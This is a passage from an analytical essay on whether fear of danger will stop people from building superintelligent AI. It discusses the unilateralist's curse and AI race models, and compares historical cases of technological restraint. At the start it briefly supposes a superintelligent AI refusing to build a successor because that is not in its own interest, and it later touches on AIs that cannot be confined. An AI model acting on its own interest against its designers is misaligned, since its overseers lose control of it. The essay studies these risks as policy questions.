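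He also points out that an AI system more intelligent than any person might itself decline to create a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it realised that a more capable successor was not in its interest.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he also writes that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters. He gives no probability for motivational defeaters, but another of his estimates implies a rough upper limit. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, without adding the condition "absent defeaters". That leaves less than one half for everything that might prevent it this century, including reluctance, technical failure and war. The estimate covers only human-level AI, so he may have expected more resistance to the later steps.

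### Rivals who would go ahead anyway

Vinge argues that a ban only lets someone else build superintelligent machines first. This is an objection to premise 2, because people may build something they consider dangerous if they think a rival's version would be worse.

Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he spoke at West Point, the US Army's military academy. Cadets and staff discussed whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. They agreed it would not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to build the AI first. One discussion among soldiers is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it shows how people can accept premise 1 and still favour building the machine.

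Vinge expected competition to weaken safety measures too. He thought any built-in rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, so competitors would favour the more dangerous one.

### A disputed danger

Premise 1 is true of only some people. LeCun called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", while other pioneers of the field take it seriously. A passage on the website of the researcher Luke Muehlhauser compares a dangerous AI to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. On this view, engineers would have to make many stupid mistakes at once to build such a thing, so a developer who agrees has no reason to be reluctant.

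Other developers may accept the danger and think it worth the risk. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, reports in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. Someone with that estimate might still go ahead in the hope of curing diseases. She also describes more personal motives. People alive today might die just before advanced AI could have greatly extended their lives, and working out how to create a mind is a fascinating project.

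Premise 2 is therefore too simple. People often accept danger in return for benefits, so a more accurate version would be that they do not build what they see as too dangerous for what it offers. The argument then requires every capable developer to agree on both how dangerous the machine is and how much danger is too much.

### No obvious place to stop

Even a developer who accepts all the premises may never reach a point at which to refuse. Suppose she would not build a machine 100 times as capable as today's, and each new model is 10% more capable than the last. Her company would pass that limit with its 49th model. Each time, she would be deciding whether to make a useful product slightly better for waiting customers.

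According to this objection, even if people feared superintelligence, their fear would not affect their decisions. Vinge also expected radical ideas to become commonplace faster as the singularity approached. If he was right, a capability that alarmed people one year might seem ordinary a few years later.

A clear line can be arbitrary, though. Many countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, even though little else about a person changes that day. Grace suggests that AI researchers and companies could agree in advance to take precautions, such as extra vetting or pausing a line of research, in well-defined situations. This would work only if they could tell when they had reached such a situation, and METR's staff have found the relevant capabilities increasingly hard to measure.

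### One willing builder in ten

Premise 3 requires every capable developer to hold back, which becomes less likely as their number grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem with a simple model. In it, several groups can each take a step that would affect everybody, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. No group knows the step's true value, so each makes an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error.

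Suppose the step is in fact harmful. A group will take it only if its error is large enough to make the harm look like a benefit. If the chance of such an error is *p* for each of *N* groups, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten groups and a *p* of 10%, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Somebody will probably build the machine, although each group is 90% likely to refrain and none of them is selfish. The same formula gives these results for other numbers of groups:

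| Groups | Each 1% likely to go ahead | Each 10% likely to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

One cited example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

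Restraint also has to last. If ten groups each had a 1% chance of going ahead in any year, the chance that at least one did so within 20 years would be 87%.

All these figures assume that the groups decide independently, but AI developers read much of the same research and can learn from each other's accidents. If ten groups always reached the same verdict, the chance that any of them went ahead would be 10% instead of 65%. If they followed a shared verdict half the time and judged separately the other half, it would be 38%. But people often still disagree after they have seen the same facts and discussed them, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, and groups that do agree can all be wrong.

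High cost reduces the number of groups that could build the machine. If only three could, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall to 27%. An expensive project also depends on investors and on suppliers of chips and electricity, any of whom might refuse. Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse works in reverse when any one participant can block a project. A developer who needed ten irreplaceable suppliers, each with a 10% chance of refusing, would have a 65% chance of losing at least one.

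A law can discourage every group in a country from going ahead. Scientists can also agree on a rule without a law, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused some genetic research. But national laws leave the same problem between countries, since the country with the most favorable view of the technology is the most likely to allow it.

Developers who know about the curse can correct for it. A group that is alone in wanting to go ahead has reason to suspect that it has made the largest error. In one of the paper's examples, a group acting alone should take the step if it estimates any benefit at all. If any of four groups could take it, each should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. This correction helps when the groups care about the common good. A company that expects to make a fortune has a reason to go ahead even if it makes no error,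 so its *p* may be much higher.

### Racing while afraid

The unilateralist's curse is about whether anyone starts building superintelligent machines. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that are already competing to build the first powerful AI and know that it could cause a disaster.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

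A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it does not mind who wins.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and both have chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, because half of all wins end in disaster, so it gains 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. But the cut also makes disaster one percentage point more likely if the team wins, which happens half the time, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team benefits from changing its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

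With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time. At a safety level of 0.5, a team making the same cut would still gain 0.005 but lose only 0.002. The teams therefore keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, safety settles at μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or at 1 if that fraction is larger than 1.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

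| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Information increases the risk in this model, because a leading team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. With the unilateralist's curse, information usually helps, since evidence about the danger tends to bring the groups' judgements together.

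The teams take risks because neither can rely on the other to choose safety, not because they are reckless. In the case with two teams and 50% risk, each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, though each would get 0.5 if both chose full safety. This supports Vinge's view that fear alone does not stop competitors. But teams in the model cannot refuse to build, so the model cannot show that people who feared the machine would join the race.

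### Grace's case against racing

Grace adds that option. She begins with an ordinary arms race between two sides. Building weapons costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything its rival has, worth ten units. Each side is better off building, whatever its rival does.

She then supposes that building anything may destroy both sides, costing each of them ten units. The table gives one side's average payoff for three chances of disaster:

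| Chance of disaster | Both build | Only this side builds | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

If disaster is certain, neither side has any reason to build, even if the other does. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. A side loses less by building if its rival builds (6 units instead of 10), but it is better off holding back if its rival holds back. Two sides that trusted each other could agree not to build, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

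With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. In between, the best choice depends on the rival. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up and that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss from disaster is 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold drops to about 8%, which is within the range that the median researcher gave. So people with ordinary estimates of the danger may not be in an arms race.

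Grace makes the point more simply in a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). According to a summary of the article, one side can pull ahead and win a normal arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

In her 2022 essay, she also considers a developer whose rival puts everything into speed and nothing into safety. In one version, uncontrolled AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a developer who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. In the model, the developer should still do so, because half the benefit of that safety work goes to the rival, who will build the AI. She warns that such models are crude and that the answer changes with the assumptions. She concludes only that racing is not obviously the right response.

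This is a good answer to people who say that competition makes restraint impossible, but it gives much less support to the prediction that people will refrain. Under her payoffs, if the chance of disaster is 50%, a side does better by building once it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to build. Ten groups that are each 10% likely to go ahead would together easily exceed that threshold, so one over-optimistic developer could lead others to build when they would have preferred to wait.

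The result also depends on what each side believes. A developer who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% will see an arms race and join it, whatever the true chance is. Grace hopes that better information will change this. She compares refusing to build deadly AI to refusing to eat sand, which requires no treaty because almost nobody wants to eat sand. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown. The comparison holds only if the danger of building such AI becomes about as obvious as the drawbacks of eating sand.

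She thinks even a large effort might delay the machine by only a couple of years, but that this could be worthwhile because safety research would continue and public opinion might shift. A delay of that length would not support the claim that nobody will ever build the machine.

### Reluctance about changing people

People who expect fear to prevent the building of superintelligent machines often expect human enhancement instead. But many people are reluctant about that too. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of American adults said that changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth would be an appropriate use of medical technology. Only 19% said the same about changing a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, and 80% said that would take the technology too far.

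Brain implants are no more popular. In a 2021 Pew survey, 56% of Americans thought widespread use of computer chips in the brain to process information faster and more accurately would be bad for society, while 13% thought it would be good.

Embryo selection meets less resistance than gene editing or implants. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of Americans surveyed would be likely to use it to improve a child's chance of getting into a top college, compared with 28% for gene editing. That much demand could support a substantial market, but selection adds only a few IQ points. Enthusiasts hope that editing and implants, the less popular methods, will achieve much more.

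These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may change their minds once a product exists and their neighbours are using it. But Grace also offers evidence from behaviour, observing that hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of people, although it could make a country more competitive. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison.

This is some of the best evidence for premise 2, because it shows people forgoing a potentially valuable technology for reasons of safety and ethics. It is also evidence against the human route. Anyone who predicts that fear will stop people from building the machines but not from enhancing humans has to explain the difference.

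If anything, reluctance is a bigger obstacle to human enhancement, because each additional enhanced person requires willing parents or a willing patient. An AI developer can go ahead without the public's participation as long as it has staff, money and computers, and no government stops it.

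## Dangerous projects of the past: which were dropped and which went on

According to the reluctance argument, people do not build what they see as dangerous. We can check this against many past cases in which groups were working on a project that they or others considered dangerous. Some groups dropped the project and some carried on.

### How researchers collect the cases

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from Katja Grace's co-founded research group AI Impacts, looks for situations where somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops a product because it loses money, and a test pilot who refuses to fly a plane that might kill him.

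To find tempting technologies that people may have declined to pursue, AI Impacts brainstorms, asks other people and searches what others have written. It then picks a promising candidate and answers a list of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and why. As of October 2023 it had not published these questions, so outsiders could not check whether it treated every case alike. By then its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates that nobody there had investigated, including airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

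Cases chosen because people showed restraint can show that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, and suggest why, but they can't show how often this happens. Estimating that would also require a matching list of dangerous and tempting projects that went ahead.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has a longer list, which at one point held about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he wrote that many still needed much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he points out that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

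Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because abandoned projects leave few traces. Few people hear about a weapon that nobody built, and those who do tend to assume it would never have worked.

This is a fair point, but records are also missing for projects that went on in secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed out of public view for most of two decades. Maas's list also includes many cases that have little to do with danger. For example, conflicts of interest ended work on French hovertrains. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, though poor batteries may explain it better.

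### The atomic bomb after Germany

The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Many of the scientists were refugees from Europe and had urged the government to act. The project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project only because of the German threat. When he heard that the threat had gone, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues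 why he was leaving.

Rotblat wrote in 1985 about why the other scientists had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. He had also heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. If so, the Soviet Union had already replaced Germany as the project's main rival.

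Later objections were about using the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In June a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before any attack on Japan. In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who did not see it before the attacks. The army tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July and dropped two on Japan in August.

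The builders had also considered whether a bomb might kill everybody. In 1942 Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, calculated that it could not. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, told her he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe disputed that anyone had calculated such a probability. A secret Los Alamos report of 1946 again found no realistic chance of ignition but recommended more work on the question.

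This episode is the closest parallel in the history of weapons to the fear of superintelligence. The scientists took the danger seriously enough to do the calculation, and they would presumably have stopped if the result had been bad. But they checked their own work in secret and under time pressure, and nobody outside the project had any say. They were lucky that they could get a clear answer from physics, because nobody can calculate in the same way whether a superintelligent machine would be safe.

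The case also shows that a rival may be needed to start a project but not to keep it going. By the time the original reason no longer applied, the project had factories, a budget, a weapon almost ready to test and new reasons to continue. One scientist could leave a project of that size without delaying it.

### A secret programme under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and was one of its three depositary states, but then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

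The Soviet armed forces wanted biological weapons, and some leading biologists supported the programme because it brought them money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that modern genetics had military uses. Part of the programme stayed inside the Ministry of Defence. In the early 1970s the government added Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines and also did some civilian work. Former officials estimated that tens of thousands of people worked in the whole system.

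Secrecy kept employees from forming objections. Managers divided the work so that most employees knew only their own part, and gave them cover stories matched to their clearance. Senior people heard that the Americans were also cheating, and the convention had no inspectors who could have shown them otherwise.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the biological weapons programme continued. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end.

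Korzekwa (2023) writes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that governments and companies will do things widely seen as unethical if they think they can get away with it, for instance by acting in secret. His example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States, by contrast, renounced biological weapons in 1969. It gave up less than it might seem, because it had a large nuclear arsenal and its officials doubted that biological weapons added much to it.

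### Children with edited genes

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A third child followed in 2019. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to protect the children from HIV, which their fathers carried. Clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus during fertility treatment, so the children had little to gain and faced unknown risks. He Jiankui, however, expected the work to make him famous.

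He had worked largely in secret, although a few foreign scientists knew of his plans. Chinese investigators said that he had forged ethical approval. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists, including two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Many countries already had stricter rules. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with possible exceptions. The other 31 had no clear ban, but no country explicitly allowed them. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator since 2015 from considering applications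 to start them.

For several years, as far as is known, no one repeated He's experiment. The restraint came under more pressure in 2025. In May three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. In October the company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Cathy Tie's company, mentioned in the critical articles of 2026, was originally called the Manhattan Project.

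These companies say their aim is to prevent disease. A company that wanted to edit children for intelligence would face the same laws and more public opposition, since far fewer people approve of that purpose. But the laws are national, so it would need only one country that allows the work.

### Cooling the planet

The most discussed form of geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would cool the Earth the way large volcanic eruptions do, by spreading particles high in the atmosphere that reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

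No single actor would receive all of that benefit. The same study estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year compared with its present climate policies. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building levees. An oil company might gain a little by protecting its market, but it could lose customers if people were outraged. The incentive to act alone is therefore at least a hundred times smaller than the full benefit.

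The trillions also depend on the method working, so some of what countries have "resisted" may never have been available. AI Impacts considers the method's risks much smaller than those of letting warming continue, but many scientists disagree. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes fears of failed harvests as weather patterns shift, and of a "termination shock" if a war or financial collapse stopped the spraying and the hidden warming arrived all at once. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of research, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly, and wants a coordinated programme to find out.

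Opposition began at the research stage. Scientists avoided the subject because they thought it would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and they published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo with a paper in 2006. By 2009, scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

Opponents then concentrated on experiments. AI Impacts counts two attempts to run outdoor tests in the stratosphere between 2010 and early 2023, and neither test took place. One was Harvard's SCoPEx project, which planned to release a little calcium carbonate dust. Its first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would only have tested the equipment, but the organisers called it off after the Indigenous Saami people and environmental groups objected. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that in 2024 residents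 of Alameda, California, objected that nobody had consulted them about a test that sprayed sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier, and that the test soon ended.

Governments will not use geoengineering without evidence that it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that could provide that evidence, partly because nobody has shown that the experiments are safe.

Private money may be breaking the loop. The American company Make Sunsets has launched balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" based on its own estimates of their effect. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that the company's unaudited accounts showed $527,318 in cash at the start of December 2026, enough for 13 months. At that size it is more of a protest than a climate policy, but it shows how little money someone needs to defy a norm.

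Stardust Solutions is a more serious company. It has raised $75 million to develop its own particles and hopes to sell the system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). In March 2026 it planned to start outdoor experiments as early as April. Douglas MacMartin, a Cornell researcher who works on solar geoengineering, thought it was moving much too fast. The UN Convention on Biological Diversity discourages large-scale use but does not explicitly forbid small commercial tests. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), co-written by one of Stardust's founders, presents engineered particles as a way to build the measuring tools that any decision would need.

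The scientific taboo on geoengineering has weakened too. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for three days in October 2026 to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, only a few years after hundreds of researchers had signed an appeal against public funding for such work. Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from the technology. But according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

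Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet on a scale large enough to matter. This restraint has lasted for decades, but it has depended on scientists' disapproval, which has weakened.

### Four shorter cases

**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created a new disease. Scientists complied, and the pause lasted less than a year. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules, which were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the experiments continued without a disaster. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by bacteria.

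**Nuclear power.** France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Italy closed all of its own after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. In the United States, regulation was the main obstacle. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023). Germany decided to close its remaining plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Closing about half of them added $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The closures avoided waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

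Judging by these numbers, fear can stop a technology even when stopping it does more harm than continuing it. But the decision may not be permanent. In *Fission for Algorithms* (November 2025), Guerra and Khlaaf argued that governments were undermining nuclear regulation to supply AI with electricity.

In **human challenge trials**, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment, which can be much faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate that using them early in the covid pandemic would have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. British researchers did not infect the first volunteers until about a year after the pandemic began, when other trials had already led to approved vaccines.

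Ethics committees account for much of the delay, because people blame them if a volunteer dies but rarely for deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. The restraint is only partial. About 30 challenge trials still start each year, or 2% of all infectious disease trials, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice.

**Mirror bacteria.** Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They thought it was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to create it and funders not to pay for it. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. They lost little by stopping,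 because chemists can make most of the useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

### The eight cases compared

| Project | Secrecy | Cost of entry | Expected gain | Who bears the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Very high | About $2 billion in the 1940s | Victory, then power over rivals | Enemy civilians, possibly everyone | Went on after its first reason had gone |
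| Soviet biological weapons | Very high | A large state programme | A weapon rivals had given up | Foreign populations, workers and neighbours | Went on for about 20 years under a ban |
| Heritable gene editing | High in 2018, lower since | One laboratory and a clinic | Fame, later perhaps a large market | The children and their descendants | One known breach, then restraint, now under pressure |
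| Geoengineering | Mostly open, though firms guard some details | Billions a year at full scale, very little for a balloon | Trillions for the world, far less for any one country | Everyone, unevenly | No large-scale use, tiny private releases |
| Recombinant DNA | Open | An ordinary laboratory | Large, for science and industry | Laboratory workers first, then the public | Short pause, then went on under rules |
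| Nuclear power | Open | Billions per plant | Billions a year for a large country | People near the plant | Dropped in some countries, kept in others |
| Human challenge trials | Open | Low for a drug company | Months saved on a vaccine | Volunteers | Rare but continuing |
| Mirror bacteria | Open | Ten or more years of research | Mostly scientific | Possibly everyone | Leading researchers have stopped |

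### What goes with restraint

Eight well-known cases can't give a reliable frequency, but they show some patterns. The two projects that went furthest against warnings or promises were both state weapons programmes run in deep secrecy. Secrecy kept out people who would have objected and kept most of the staff from knowing enough to object. In the open cases, opponents could find out about a flight or a reactor in time to fight it.

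Restraint is also easier when those who hold back lose little. Nobody was waiting for a product from mirror bacteria, and the United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. According to Korzekwa, the biggest reason to doubt that AI Impacts' three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who would have captured the value. In two of them, geoengineering and challenge trials, the public would have got most of the benefit, while any organisation that acted would have taken much of the blame. Germany is a better example of costly restraint, since it paid billions of dollars a year to do without reactors it already owned.

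The stage of a project matters at least as much. Scientists gave up mirror bacteria before anybody had built any, and for decades geoengineering hardly got beyond a few papers. Los Alamos had already spent the money and assembled the people when the original reason for the project disappeared. Korzekwa thinks that scientists have most influence early on, when the public and governments defer to them. He adds that blocking a technology's use slows its development, because builders improve and cut costs with practice. American reactor builders, for example, lost that practice after about 1970.

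He also found that opponents of a technology keep citing past disasters, such as Fukushima. But a disaster can only turn the public against a technology if the public hears about it. The accident at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, yet it did not stop the Soviet programme, because officials lied about the cause.

Much of the restraint was temporary or local. The Asilomar scientists paused to write rules, and a reactor that was unthinkable in Italy was normal in France. Maas concludes that the record is imperfect but better than pure self-interest would predict. That seems right, and it refutes the claim that people always build whatever gives them an advantage. But it doesn't show that people refuse to build whatever they fear, since many people in the Manhattan Project knew how dangerous the bomb was and built it anyway.

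### Where AI fits

According to AI Impacts, AI resembles geoengineering in that a single actor could affect the whole world, the rules are unclear, and the possible benefits far exceed the direct costs. Building AGI will probably cost enough to limit the number of builders, but not so much that only the largest countries can afford it. But computers get cheaper faster than the aircraft needed for geoengineering, so the number of capable builders could grow more quickly.

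Maas lists conditions that seem to have helped groups hold back: a long path to an uncertain reward with nothing profitable to sell on the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. The first condition marks the most important difference between AI and geoengineering. A geoengineer earns almost nothing until a government decides to cool the planet, whereas an AI developer can sell each model and use the income to build the next. Korzekwa also expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power.

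A taboo would come late now, because a very large number of people have already built careers in AI. Climate scientists could keep geoengineering out of their journals when hardly anyone worked on it. Rules would also be harder to enforce than they are for nuclear power. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while it is being built, but a data centre training a dangerous AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

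Even a rule that worked as well as nuclear regulation might not be enough. Stopping nine reactors out of ten avoids about nine-tenths of the nuclear waste, but if governments stop nine superintelligence projects out of ten, the tenth could still cause the whole disaster. AI is closer to mirror bacteria in this respect, because one release might be too many. But unlike AI companies, the scientists who gave up mirror bacteria were not competing for customers.

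AI does appear on Maas's list. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. The programme had delivered less than its backers hoped, so it is a poor example of people refusing to build something they feared. It shows that a government can abandon the goal when the work yields too little, but AI developers now face the opposite situation.

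Of the eight projects, recombinant DNA may be the closest match to AI, since it also promised large profits and worried the people who worked on it. Those researchers agreed to a pause because it was short and they expected to resume. Their rules covered experiments whose worst results were supposed to stay inside a sealed laboratory. If Vinge was right that nobody can confine a superhuman machine, AI developers could not rely on containment in the same way.

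## How AI developers have acted under opposition

AI developers now have their own record to compare with those earlier projects. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead Epoch's index, paused some training, held back models and asked for limits on their industry. They also kept releasing better models. Whether this counts as reluctance depends on how dangerous people think the technology is and on what the companies gave up.

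### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The question had three versions, which went to different researchers:

| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
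|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so answers to the last version should be no higher than answers to the first. The median was twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. This matters when such numbers are used in a model. One version of Grace's arms race, for example, has a threshold of 8%, which lies between the two medians of 5% and 10%, so the median researcher is above or below it depending on the wording.

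Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more willing to answer. Even so, 5% is a very high risk for people to accept, about 17,000 times the risk at which Arthur Compton reportedly would have stopped work on the atomic bomb. Most of the researchers presumably kept working in AI, though many study problems that have little to do with superintelligence.

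Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In surveys that Pew published in April 2025, 47% of 1,013 AI experts said they were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of 5,410 American adults.

Few people in the field wanted to stop altogether. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) proposed hard limits on the computing power used to train and run a neural network. He thought most people would find it sane not to build machines smarter than themselves, but called this "a rare position in the AI community".

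### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed the statement, along with more than 100,000 other people, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Such a ban would be active prevention in Chalmers's terms, so the signers evidently did not expect developers to hold back by themselves.

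Polls find plenty of public support for caution about AI, but pollsters asked different questions. Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed, while the Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI. The AP-NORC Center asked about the pace of AI development in general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

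| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025, 3,128 people | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 people | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% supported fast development with little regulation |
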